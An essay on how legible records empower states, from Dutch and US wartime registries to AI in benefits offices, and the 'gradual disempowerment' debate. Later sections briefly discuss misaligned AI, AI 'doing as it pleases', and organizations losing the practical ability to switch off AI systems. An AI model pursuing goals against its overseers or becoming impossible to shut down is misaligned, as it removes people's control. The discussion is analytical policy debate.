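China's health codes depended on local officials. During the COVID-19 pandemic, apps gave people a green, yellow or red code based on their travel and possible contact with the virus, and those without a green code could be confined or turned away from public places. In *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm*, the sociologist Chuncheng Liu found that the algorithm was unreliable by itself, and that local staff had to gather information and correct its results. Local staff therefore regained some of the discretion that had moved to the system's designers.

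Staff who can correct a health code can also falsify one. In June 2022, officials in the city of Zhengzhou turned the codes of 1,317 people red. All of them had money in troubled rural banks, and some had planned to protest. The city later punished five officials. Within days, a handful of people could repurpose the health code to stop protests, as the deliberate capture account would predict.

Language models could restore some of the attention that clerks once gave to unusual cases. In January 2025 the *Guardian* reported that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was using an AI system called "white mail" to read the roughly 25,000 letters and emails it received each day. The system picked out the most vulnerable people so that officials could help them first, and it did in a day what had taken human readers weeks. The department had decided that the people writing to it did not need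 to know about the system.

Other offices have brought software closer to the decision itself. In 2024 Nevada hired Google to build a system that would read transcripts of unemployment appeals and draft rulings for a human referee to approve. Dutch officials came to rely too heavily on software that offered this kind of partial support. A referee with a long queue and a well-written draft has little reason to check the transcript, even though an appeal is when someone is supposed to check it.

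Public evidence about these systems mostly concerns speed. To know whether claimants are better off, a benefits agency would have to randomly sample letters and appeals, have experienced caseworkers decide them without seeing the model's answer, and count the disagreements. It would also have to examine the letters the model ranked lowest, because someone had to define "vulnerable" for the model, and that definition might exclude a letter from Antoine about harvest wages.

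## Why do records outlast the purpose they were collected for?

A letter in which Antoine explains his harvest wages may stay on file for decades after the benefits agency has settled his claim. Someone could later search it for another purpose, such as finding the names of farmers who pay their pickers in cash. Repurposing records in this way is often harmless, but in two well-documented cases from the 1940s, officials used ordinary population records against the people in them.

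### The Dutch population register

In 1938 H. W. Methorst, the head of the Dutch statistics office, reported good progress on a register that would follow each person "from cradle to grave". He expected it to simplify the work of town halls and help social research (Seltzer and Anderson, *The Dark Side of Numbers*, 2001). Germany invaded the Netherlands in 1940, and by early 1941 J. L. Lentz, Methorst's successor as head of population registration, had adapted the system to register Jews, as well as Roma and Sinti.

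*The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) describes how the German administration ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register in January 1941. 160,820 people did so, and hardly anyone is known to have refused. Town halls copied each person's answers onto a card in the population register and sent the forms to a national inspectorate, which used them to make two copies of a card index. One copy went to the German agency that chose whom to send to Westerbork, a transit camp. The work took months, and the German security police did not want to wait, so they had municipalities draw up separate lists. Trains began to leave Westerbork for the death camps in July 1942.

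Of those who had registered, the Nazis classified about 140,000 as fully Jewish. Only 27% of them survived, compared with 60% of Jews in Belgium and 75% in France. Seltzer and Anderson think the Dutch register played an important part in the low survival rate. They report that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and suggest that the refugees had avoided registering. But Croes found no nationwide difference in survival between Jews of German and Dutch nationality.

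Croes also found that survival varied widely within the country, although every municipality had registered Jews in the same way. About 52% survived in Enschede, 25% in Amsterdam and 12% in Winschoten. Survival rates were lower where more local policemen were pro-German. Croes concludes that registration could at most make persecution easier and did not guarantee its success.

That is convincing up to a point, but a cause present in every town can raise all their death rates without explaining why some were higher than others. A better test would include places where nobody registered the Jewish population.

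Tammes (2009), in *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden* ("The importance of registering Jews for the destruction of Jews"), compared 21 countries and areas that Nazi Germany occupied or that collaborated with it. Where officials had registered all Jews beforehand, the death rate ranged from 18% in Bulgaria to 92% in Kavala, a Greek town under Bulgarian rule. In three of the four areas with no registration, it was 90% or more. The death rate was on average 10.6 percentage points higher with each step down from full registration, first to partial or late registration and then to none, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

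In much of eastern Europe, German units shot people in or near their home towns, and local collaborators could tell them who was Jewish. A survivor from Kavala said the registration there was pointless because everyone already knew. Denmark was the exception among the unregistered areas. The Jewish community's leaders had moved its papers to public archives, so German raids on its offices found little. After a warning leaked out, resistance groups took about 7,200 of the country's 8,000 Jews to Sweden by boat.

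Tammes's comparison with eastern Europe shows that the killers did not need a register. The Dutch register may still have increased the death toll, since eastern Europe differed from the Netherlands in too many other ways for the comparison to rule that out. Belgium is a closer match. Every municipality there also registered Jews, yet most Jews survived, so registration alone cannot explain the difference in survival rates between the two countries. A register probably helps persecutors most when they lack willing local informants, because it can partly replace what neighbours know about one another.

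In April 1946, after the liberation, the Dutch authorities told municipalities to send in every card marked with a "J" to be destroyed. But many municipalities had kept copies of the lists they had made for the security police, and Croes and Tammes used these copies to work out who had survived.

### The American census

The American promise of confidentiality began with businesses, which feared that regulators and competitors would see their answers. *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2009) describes how President Taft extended it to individuals in 1910, when he proclaimed that no one could be harmed by answering the census. But during the First World War, officials used the answers to find men who had not registered for military service, on the grounds that a proclamation was not a law. In the 1920s the Census Bureau gave the tax authorities children's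 ages to help them enforce a tax on businesses that used child labour. A 1929 law restricted personal answers to statistical use and barred anyone from using them to a person's detriment.

Anderson and Seltzer, in *Discussion* (2006), trace how that protection was lost. In late 1939 the Justice Department and military intelligence proposed a law that would let them see individual answers in cases involving espionage or national defence. The census director, William Austin, objected, and the government dropped the idea, partly because it might discourage people from answering the 1940 census. Austin had to retire in early 1941. His successor, J. C. Capt, began working to change the law within days of his appointment, but Congress did not pass the change until March 1942, in the Second War Powers Act.

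By then the bureau was already helping the army without giving it any names. It published its first tables on people of Japanese ancestry two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. It later supplied maps showing how many of them lived on each city block and sent a senior statistician to San Francisco to assist with the removals. The government eventually held about 120,000 people in camps. In LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible*, former census director Kenneth Prewitt explains that the figures identified nobody but showed the authorities which blocks to go to.

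Anderson and Seltzer call such figures "meso data". They are totals rather than personal records, but they cover areas small enough to guide people on the ground, as the Amsterdam map of 1941 did. Anderson and Seltzer want statistical agencies to consider whether releasing such figures could expose a vulnerable group. Prewitt, in *Statistics in the National Interest* (2006), replies that if agencies judged releases by their potential harm to groups, they would publish fewer and fewer statistics, and that preventing such harm is a job for politicians. His concern is reasonable, since minority groups often want detailed figures as evidence of discrimination. But in 1942 the politicians had ordered the removals, so they could not be relied on to prevent the harm.

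For decades the bureau denied that it had also handed over names. In 2007 Anderson and Seltzer found proof in the files of another office. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* reports that in August 1943 the treasury secretary asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, and that the bureau supplied them within seven days. The stated reason was a threat against the president, made 17 months earlier by a man who had since been hospitalized with schizophrenia.

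Seltzer thinks the speed suggests that such requests were routine, but the files contain no similar list for any other area. Kincannon (2009), a later census director, complains in *Comment on Article by Anderson and Seltzer* that the two researchers treat patchy records as a sign of conspiracy. This may be a fair criticism of their inferences about other requests, but it doesn't apply to the Washington list, because the memos for it survive.

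### Officials with a reason to look

In the Netherlands the occupiers intended the harm, and in the United States the president and the army did. It is less obvious why the record keepers helped. In the twentieth-century cases that Seltzer and Anderson examined, ideology, patriotism and fear seemed to matter less than career opportunities and professional zeal, though they warn that these cases may not be typical. In March 1942 Capt urged his statistician in San Francisco not to let old bureau habits hold him back, and added that the bureau should receive "official and public recognition for all its work".

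The people who wanted access to the records had different aims. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, complained in 1940 that the Census Bureau kept refusing to give his agents information about suspects, but in 1942 he argued that security did not justify the mass removal of Japanese Americans.

Records can outlast the policy they were meant to serve. In the 1930s, Belgian officials in Rwanda used a population register to fix people's identity as Hutu or Tutsi, mainly to support a policy that favoured Tutsis. The Belgians switched their support to the Hutus in 1959, and Rwanda became independent in 1962, but local offices kept recording people as Hutu or Tutsi. In 1994 the organizers of the genocide used the register to help plan the killing of Tutsis.

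These cases partly fit both accounts. The final use was deliberate, which is consistent with the capture account. But Methorst wanted efficient town halls, and he could not have known who would be running them three years later. A government that builds a register also leaves it to later governments, which may use it for other purposes.

### Why errors might add up

Wartime emergencies are rare, but Alston and Carugati argue that peacetime democracies also gradually make their citizens more legible. Many officials, such as detectives solving cases and tax inspectors looking for evaders, always have reasons to want more information. Reusing an existing record also costs little, because of the economies of scope that helped Chile design new taxes. Citizens often want more legibility too, for instance when they support alerts for missing children or cameras that find stolen cars.

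Courts and legislatures can correct the balance, though a court may restrict the police more or less than most citizens would like. Alston and Carugati argue that the effects of too little restriction last longer than those of too much, without claiming that courts and legislatures always do too little. If a court allows too much collection, the data remain when it changes its mind, and by then agencies have budgets and contracts that depend on them. If it protects privacy too strictly, the next government can start collecting again or a new technology can bypass the ruling.

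They say that corrections in favour of privacy fall short in three ways:

- *They come late.* American intelligence agencies were collecting telephone records in bulk by 2006, under a law passed in 2001. The public learned of it in 2013, and Congress ended it in 2015. By then a secret court had renewed the programme more than thirty times.
- *They look forward.* The 2015 law limited future collection but left the existing records in place. Similarly, a new requirement to get a warrant does not reopen old cases.
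- *They leak.* A rule for one agency may not bind another that can reach the same data. A lawsuit in Oregon alleges that the state police let federal immigration officers search state databases for years, despite a state law meant to limit such cooperation.

An invented example shows how this could produce a one-way trend even if courts and legislatures had no bias. Suppose they are equally likely to err by one unit towards legibility or towards privacy. Of these shocks, 90% of those towards legibility last, but only 50% of those towards privacy do. The average change per shock is

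(0.5 × 0.9) − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20

After ten shocks, society has moved an average of two units towards legibility. To prevent any drift, about 64% of the shocks would have to favour privacy, because 0.36 × 0.9 roughly equals 0.64 × 0.5. A court that wanted to preserve the balance would therefore have to favour privacy often enough to look biased.

The drift is also hard to notice. After ten shocks, there is still about a one-in-six chance that people have more privacy than when they started. It would take about 66 shocks for the average drift to be twice as large as the typical random variation. Someone who had watched only a few major cases could honestly conclude that gains and losses in privacy were balancing out.

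Alston and Carugati think the real danger comes when technology speeds up. Suppose the number of shocks doubles every decade, while citizens and courts can reverse at most half a unit of accumulated drift in each one:

| Decade | Shocks | Average drift | Drift left after correction | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

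The system seems to work for twenty years and then falls behind, even though it works as well as it did before. Alston and Carugati illustrate how fast things can change with Flock Safety, a company founded in 2017 that now has about 90,000 number-plate cameras in about 6,000 American municipalities. They say the first comprehensive state law on such cameras took effect only in March 2026.

The table is based on the assumption that correction never gets faster. A regulator with its own software might keep up better than a court that waits years for a suitable case, and a legislature can make a surveillance law expire on a set date unless it votes to renew it. But some new tools make correction harder. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not show that it had affected them, which is hard to do when the programme is secret.

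The larger weakness is that nobody has measured the two survival rates. Alston and Carugati support their claim with well-chosen American examples, but one of their cases points the other way. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, software that hides who is paying whom in cryptocurrency. After an appeals court ruled against it in 2024, the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. This step towards legibility lasted less than three years, possibly because it was a ban and left no store of records. If so, the theory applies more to decisions that create data than to decisions that favour the state in general.

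### Buying what an agency may not collect

An agency can also get around a limit on collecting data by buying it. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by companies. Since the 1970s the Supreme Court has also held that people generally lose its protection for information they give to a bank or a phone company. In 2018 the court made an exception that requires police to get a warrant for more than about a week of a phone's past locations from the phone company. But a weather app may collect the same person's movements and sell them to a data broker, who can sell them to an agency under an ordinary contract, without a warrant.

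Alston and Carugati cite a 2022 study of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the US deportation agency, which had bought much of its information. It could get data on drivers' locations in cities home to about three-quarters of the US population, and could locate three in four adults through utility records. People had given their addresses to get electricity connected, and most could hardly have refused.

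Purchased data are most useful when combined. Ball notes that someone who links a TikTok account to a shop for a discount may have tied an anonymous profile to a real name and even a home address. An agency can legally buy that connection, and AI can find it among millions of others, which in the past would have required analysts.

This also reduces the value of older safeguards. Prewitt told Scientific American in 2007 that census data were becoming a poor source for surveillance compared with the records of credit card companies and electronic tollbooths. The census law could therefore stay in force without making Americans any harder to find.

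Government purchases of data fit the drift theory well, because they show how a privacy protection can lose its effect without anyone repealing it. It is less clear that they are unplanned. An official who buys location data because a court has restricted the other way of getting it is avoiding the limit on purpose, even if Congress never meant to allow such purchases.

### Did the reversals last?

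If the theory is right, victories for privacy should tend to wear away. Three well-known European ones give a mixed picture.

West Germany planned a census for 1983, and many people threatened to boycott it. The Federal Constitutional Court halted the count and ruled in December that people have a right to "informational self-determination", meaning a say in who uses their data and for what. The court accepted most of the questions but objected mainly to a plan to let local authorities use the answers to correct their own registers, which would have turned a statistical survey into an administrative record. The government rewrote the law and held the census in 1987.

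The principle has survived for more than forty years and influenced data protection well beyond Germany. But the judges had also warned about a single personal number that could connect all official files. In 2021 Germany passed a law to use the tax number, which every resident has, as a common identifier in about fifty registers. The law was meant to spare people from giving the same documents to several offices, and it included an online page showing them which offices had exchanged their data. Critics argued that the law broke with the 1983 judgment. The ban on using census answers for administration has lasted, but the separation between official files has weakened.

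Britain went further in 2010, when a new government scrapped identity cards and the national register behind them. Officials physically destroyed the register's disks early the next year. Alston and Carugati say this kind of correction, which removes data the state already holds, rarely happens. It was unusually easy in Britain because only about 15,000 people had cards and hardly any agency relied on the register.

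The data from the first British scheme never came back, but in September 2025 another government revived the idea, announcing a digital identity that people would need in order to prove their right to work. After strong opposition, it dropped the compulsory part in January 2026. A ratchet would have left more of the first scheme in place. The British case looks more like a long argument that opponents of identity systems have to win every time, because supporters can try again after several defeats.

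The Dutch reversal was the shortest-lived. The SyRI system let public bodies combine data on work, taxes, benefits and housing to flag people who might be committing fraud, and authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system chose people. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. But that December the lower house of parliament passed a bill that let public bodies, and in some cases private ones, pool data to fight crime and fraud. The senate approved it in 2024. Opponents called it "Super SyRI", although it had more safeguards than the original.

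A law that parliament debated for four years is hard to describe as drift. *We are not our data* (2026), by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, similarly argues that the Dutch government in general has deliberately chosen to centralize data and has accepted that this will make life harder for people who do not fit the system. The Dutch law doesn't support the capture account either, because parliament can openly choose efficiency without intending to control anyone.

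In all three countries, the system people had objected to never returned or was permanently changed, but a related one appeared later under a different law. Whether this supports the theory depends on whether the later system counts as a return of the earlier one. The cases are also famous, which makes them a poor sample. A fairer test would list every law and ruling in a few countries that expanded or restricted access to records, and check which were still effective ten years later. If roughly 90% of expansions and 50% of restrictions lasted that long, about two dozen of each would probably be enough to show the difference.

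Privacy has had some quiet successes. In 1965 American social scientists proposed a national data centre to hold the records of the statistical agencies. The government never built it, and the controversy helped lead to the Privacy Act of 1974. However, *Statistical Dèjá Vu* (Kraus, 2013) traces the plan's later successors.

The American census is the strongest counterexample. Congress let the wartime exception to census confidentiality expire in 1947. In 1961 the Supreme Court weakened confidentiality again by ruling that the government could demand a paper company's own copies of its census forms, but Congress overturned the decision within a year. The bureau now promises that people's answers "cannot be used against you in any way" (quoted in *The Missing History of the Disclosure of Individual Responses*, 2022).

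Unlike most privacy rules, this protection had the support of businesses and statisticians. The statisticians wanted it because people who expect to suffer for their answers will lie or refuse to give any. In the 1920s, when a congressional committee threatened to subpoena data on individual car makers, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics reportedly said he would burn the records first. He could not do his job unless companies told him the truth. An agency that buys its data, or infers them from traces people leave behind, has no such reason to protect the people in its files.

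## Would a state that can read everyone still need its citizens?

Governments may treat people well partly because they need them to pay taxes, work, serve in the army and obey most laws without constant policing. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could end this dependence. Governments would then have less reason to care what citizens want, even if elections continued.

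### The argument in steps

The part of their argument that concerns states runs as follows:

1. *States serve people partly because they depend on them.* Elections are the visible way for citizens to influence a government, but dependence may matter more. Governments that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse orders or stand aside during an uprising.
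2. *AI can replace what people supply.* If AI does most of the work, most tax revenue will come from the profits of AI rather than from wages. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance need fewer soldiers and police. AI could also draft laws and make decisions that officials and judges make now.
3. *Governments have reasons to replace people.* They compete with other countries, and AI promises cheaper administration. It also promises control, because software that works as intended does not take bribes, build its own power base or refuse an order on grounds of conscience.
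4. *Democracy may survive in form while people lose influence.* Citizens still vote and politicians still sign laws, but AI systems advise the politicians, write the laws and carry them out. A government that no longer relies on people's cooperation risks little by ignoring protests or taking back civil liberties.

People in such a country might not notice much wrong. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which crime and petty corruption fall and public services improve, but citizens can no longer influence the government or even understand what it does. In their harsher outcome, people lose basic freedoms and the state treats them as a nuisance to manage.

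The argument mixes unplanned disempowerment with deliberate capture. Governments can adopt AI to save money or keep up with rivals without wanting to control anyone, but a ruler who replaces police officers because they might refuse an order does want control. Pressure from rival states is also weaker than it was for the princes Tilly described, because badly run states now rarely disappear.

### What reading people replaces

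A government that lived on taxes from data centres could do without workers while knowing nothing about them, not even where Antoine lives. Legibility affects a different kind of dependence, because governments have also needed people to follow rules when nobody is checking and to tell officials what is going on. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an online essay from 2026, similarly treats surveillance, work and military force as separate ways in which AI could weaken citizens.

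The effect on voluntary compliance is easiest to see with tax. Suppose Antoine owes €1,000 on wages he received in cash, and inspectors who catch him will collect the €1,000 plus a fine of the same amount. If he cares only about money, he will pay when the chance of getting caught is above 50%, because half of €2,000 is €1,000. A tax office that can check only one worker in twenty would need a fine of €19,000 to have the same effect. Otherwise it has to hope that Antoine is willing to pay. If his employer reports every wage and software compares the reports with tax returns, the chance of getting caught approaches 100%, and Antoine's opinion of the government no longer affects its revenue.

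Better records can also replace informers. According to the online essay, watching a population once took large numbers of informers, police officers and analysts. An informer could lie, keep quiet or warn the person under suspicion. Police who can search messages and phone locations depend less on neighbours who are willing to talk.

Local officials are a more complicated case. Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, cites a study by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso of the US federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905. The study used the fact that railways and telegraph lines reached different places at different times. Where politicians in Washington struggled to monitor their agents, they relied on small offices and people they trusted personally. Once monitoring became easier, the bureaucracy grew.

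In nineteenth-century America, better information led the government to employ more people. Similarly, in colonial Mexico, the Spanish crown replaced local elites with its own agents once it could monitor what was going on. Better information changed whom these rulers depended on, but they still needed people to do the work. AI could be different, because the technology that checks an official's decisions may also be able to make them.

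A country can therefore become more legible without replacing its workers, or replace its workers without becoming more legible:

| | The economy needs most people's work | AI does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| The state knows little about individuals | People can hide income, and strikes hurt | People can hide income, but strikes do little harm |
| The state can read nearly everyone | People can hide little, but strikes hurt | People can hide little, and strikes do little harm |

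The Antoine of 1836 lived in a country that belongs in the top left of this table, and the present-day Antoine lives in one that belongs in the bottom left. Only a country in the bottom right would fit the full argument of Kulveit and colleagues.

Even there, the government would depend on somebody. A tax office that doesn't need Antoine's honesty still needs his employer's reports and the company that maintains its software. If most revenue came from five AI companies, they could bargain with the government far more easily than millions of separate taxpayers can.

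### Does being needed protect people?

The political scientist Margaret Levi did much to shape the idea that governments rely on willing taxpayers. In *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, Levi (2019) describes most tax payment as quasi-voluntary compliance. The law requires people to pay, but they do so partly because they trust the government and feel obliged to it. *Citizen Compliance*, a paper that draws on her 1988 book *Of Rule and Revenue*, adds that force is an expensive alternative. One example is the French practice of lodging soldiers with late payers.

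According to Levi, people judge a government trustworthy if it keeps its promises, follows procedures that seem fair in their time and place, and shows that it can and will punish those who don't contribute. She reasons similarly about people who volunteer for military service and calls their agreement contingent consent. A government that wants cheap revenue and willing soldiers therefore has a practical reason to behave well, which supports the first step of Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

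But punishing people who don't contribute requires information about them. Antoine might pay more willingly if he knew that the vineyard owner could not hide income either. Up to a point, better records could strengthen voluntary compliance instead of replacing it. Yet a government that can collect the money anyway may stop bothering with promises and fair procedures. To find out which effect is larger, researchers could check whether tax offices that receive more automatic reports become quicker or slower to settle taxpayers' complaints.

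Levi's account of American trade unions shows that people can be needed and still lose influence. More than 35% of private-sector workers belonged to a union in 1954, but by 2016 only 6.4% did. Employers needed workers throughout, and productivity rose, yet real wages fell in recent decades. Levi points to governments that ignored or helped employers' campaigns against unions. She also points to the unions themselves, which had left out many low-paid workers and concentrated on gains for their own members. Workers could still withhold their labour, but fewer had a union to help them do it together.

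Being needed also protects a population better than it protects any particular person or group. The Chinese government under Mao depended on its farmers' harvests, but that did not prevent the famine. The German occupiers of the Netherlands could do without the work of the country's Jews, and they murdered most of them.

These cases show that being needed isn't enough, but they don't show whether people can keep their influence when they aren't needed. The example of retired people suggests that they might. Governments don't need their labour and spend a great deal on their pensions, yet politicians in many democracies work hard to win their votes. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and many have children who would object if the government abandoned them. If nearly everyone were economically unnecessary, they would have no such group of workers to support them.

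### What oil money did

Oil states are a test of what happens when a government needs less from its citizens. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its people. Kulveit and colleagues say these governments are freer to ignore citizens and can use the money to buy the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups.

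In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) disputed that oil has this effect. They objected that most studies compared different countries over short periods, so oil states might have been less democratic for other reasons, such as their history before anyone found oil. They assembled data going back to 1800, compared countries with their own past, and found no general tendency for natural resources to prevent democracy. They also examined 53 countries that relied on resources and concluded that 45 were either better off politically or unaffected.

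Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the result depended on the period. Most of the two centuries provide little evidence about oil's effects. No country produced even $100 worth per person a year, in 2007 dollars, until 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies also kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. In the 1970s, governments seized the companies' assets or forced the companies to accept new contracts, and the money went to the state.

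Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without much oil did so more than twice as often. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers, the difference was fivefold. They also point out that Haber and Menaldo's count of 53 countries had no comparison group, so it could not show that while many oil states became somewhat more democratic, other countries became much more so.

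The oil was there before the 1970s, but it began to hinder democracy only after governments controlled the income from it. This timing is good evidence that the money mattered, rather than something else about oil countries. Other things also changed in those years, including the oil price, so the evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide. It still fits the idea that governments concede less when they don't depend on taxpayers for revenue.

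This evidence is a limited guide to AI. Andersen and Ross measured how often dictatorships became democratic, not whether oil money destroyed existing democracies. Canada and the United States were among the eleven countries they tracked as major producers since 1960, and both were still democracies half a century later. Many rulers also used national oil companies to hand out jobs and favours, which would be harder for a government that taxed private AI companies under published laws.

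If AI companies kept most of their profits, as the oil companies once did, the government would not become a rentier state. But citizens might have even less influence over those companies than over a government.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the oil comparison to AI, arguing that governments should tax AI use soon, before they depend mainly on AI revenue and lose their reason to look after citizens. But it names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Many people there live comfortably, though they can't vote out their rulers. Their situation is closer to Kulveit and colleagues' milder outcome, in which people lose influence without becoming poor. The proposed tax would also make governments more reliant on AI revenue, so it would help only if they tied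 the money to lasting rights for citizens.

*AI and the Economy* (2026) is more optimistic, because economic growth could bring governments more revenue for public services without higher tax rates. That may well happen, but richer governments do not always listen to their citizens, as the oil states show.

### Who would lose power?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson agrees that governments could lose their incentive to serve ordinary citizens, but he expects power to become extremely concentrated among some people, rather than everyone losing it. If AI did all the work, the income would go to people who owned AI and other capital, and presidents and company directors would still be in charge.

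His main exception is misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those of the people it works for. He thinks leaders could ask an aligned AI whether they were about to lose control and get an honest answer. In an essay he describes as rough notes, he guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

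Davidson also thinks the few people at the top could coordinate. Only a small number of countries and companies lead in AI, and they deal with one another repeatedly. This lets each side punish a rival that breaks an agreement, so cooperation can last even if a side would gain from cheating once.

Kulveit and colleagues replied in the comments, where Kulveit doubts that the person formally in charge would keep real power. British officials collect taxes in the King's name, but he no longer has much say in how much they collect or how the government spends it. Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to serve the institution rather than any individual in it. If they served one person, such as a president, the country would have become a personal dictatorship, which many people would resist. Davidson asks why leaders would not foresee their loss of power and change the systems' goals.

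The comparison with kings helps Kulveit less than it first appears to. As another commenter pointed out, English kings lost power through open conflict. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne. The British monarchy shows that formal and real power can separate, but much of that separation came from fights with people who wanted the power for themselves.

Another *Gradual Disempowerment* author questioned how easily leaders could coordinate. Two governments that would both gain from an agreement may still fail to reach one because they can't agree on how to divide the gains. Some leaders might also knowingly accept a bad long-term bargain, such as a century of wealth and power followed by AI doing as it pleases. Rivals would then have to match them or fall behind.

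Davidson describes another obstacle while making the best case he can for the other side. Country A's AI can't confirm that Country B's AI will keep an agreement unless it can inspect how B trained its AI, but B won't allow that because A's AI might pass on what it learned. Davidson found the other side's case more convincing than he had expected, though still less worrying than someone deliberately using AI to seize power.

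Antoine loses his influence whether or not a few leaders keep their power. Davidson concedes that a small elite could end up with extreme power without anyone in it trying to get it, because its members let competition and markets run their course while everyone else became less important. This would be emergent disempowerment for most people, but the elite would see it as luck and have little reason to reverse it.

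As a remedy, he suggests that a government could tax AI, give everyone a share of the money, and require by law that they invest it and spend only the interest. People would then have their own incomes and would not depend on yearly decisions about benefits. At a return of 4%, an income of €20,000 a year would require €500,000 per person, or €25 trillion for a country of 50 million people. Until their investments grew that large, people would still depend on annual payments.

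Kulveit and colleagues object to such remedies because they make people rely more on the state. Today, a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may have nothing. A government that enforces everyone's right to their investments could also stop enforcing it. Davidson's scheme would make it harder to cut people's incomes quietly, since the government would have to seize property instead of reducing a payment. But it would not give people anything they could withhold from the government in response.

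### Waiting for the harm to appear

Davidson considers this problem less urgent than a sudden coup. Because the change would be gradual, people could watch it happen, understand it better than they do now, and use powerful AI to respond. *How to Count AIs* (2026) likewise argues that the remedies for this kind of disempowerment are political, since people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

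Votes give people in democracies an advantage that citizens of most oil dictatorships never had. But Kulveit and colleagues predict that voting will continue but matter less, so the existence of elections can't show whether a state still needs its citizens. A better test would be whether a government still changed course after losing an election.

Dependence on AI could make a late response difficult. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that the most obvious drawbacks of restraining AI will grow as the economy, the military and daily life come to rely on it. People who benefit from AI may also oppose restraint, although lost jobs or criminal misuse could turn them against the technology. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organization can keep the legal right to switch off a system but lose the practical ability, because it has no other way to do the work. A benefits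 agency that had dismissed its caseworkers could lawfully turn off its software, but would then be unable to pay Antoine on Friday.

Agencies can prevent this by keeping trained staff and backup systems, and by practising the switch to them. But they would have to pay for people and equipment they rarely used, and a finance ministry looking for savings would probably cut those first.

Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal show how slowly governments may respond even to obvious harm, since both continued for years after the first warnings. Courts, journalists and voters eventually forced changes, which supports Davidson. But these victims could point to a letter and a sum of money. Citizens who slowly lose influence receive no such letter, and people may disagree about whether the loss is happening.

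*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a government that attends to visible crises and neglects slow changes. The result follows from the model's assumptions, so it is weak evidence about real governments.

Responding to problems as they appear would require some way to notice them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* proposes asking how far a government depends on widely shared work and taxation, and how many people must cooperate before it can use force. Governments could already publish some of these figures, such as the share of revenue that comes from wages, or how long each agency could operate without its software. It would be an early warning if a country's dependence on its people fell for years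 while elections continued as normal.

### A state too strong or too weak

Kulveit and colleagues mostly worry about a state that becomes strong enough to ignore its citizens. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, think AI could also leave the state too weak. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They use the idea of a narrow corridor, from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In the corridor, the state is strong enough to keep order and provide services, while society is strong enough to restrain it. On one side is a "despotic Leviathan", which crushes society. On the other is an "absent Leviathan", which can't protect people from one another. (Leviathan is the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for the state.)

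The despotic version could come partly from better enforcement of ordinary laws. Many laws work tolerably only because officials overlook minor offences. In 2022, US regulators had Tesla recall driving software that rolled through stop signs. Human drivers often do this at empty junctions, and a police officer can let it pass. If cameras and AI caught every such offence, the same law would feel much harsher. Bullock and colleagues hope that strict enforcement would expose bad laws and lead legislators to change them. Legislators are more likely to do so when a law annoys most voters than when it affects only seasonal workers.

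Better reading could also make enforcement fairer. The US tax authority audits many low-income people who claim a particular tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for older software to check. More capable AI could examine the complicated returns of the rich. Whether it did would depend on what the government chose to look for and how much influence the rich had over that choice.

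People and companies can also use AI to hide things. Bullock and colleagues expect a "legibility arms race", in which one side builds tools to observe people and the other uses AI to create false identities and complicated financial arrangements. Billions of AI agents acting for their users could also produce more activity than officials could follow. But the people with most to hide can often afford the best tools, so a wealthy investor might become harder to read while Antoine remained as easy to read as before, because his employer reports his wages.

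Hammond had already predicted in 2023 that liberal governments would weaken relative to the rest of society. He expected private organizations to adopt AI faster and face fewer legal limits on its use. He imagined an almost perfect AI lie detector. The US Constitution would let a defendant refuse the test, but an employer could analyse a secret recording of a worker's face. US law restricts employers' use of lie detectors, but Hammond doubted that anyone could enforce it in such a case.

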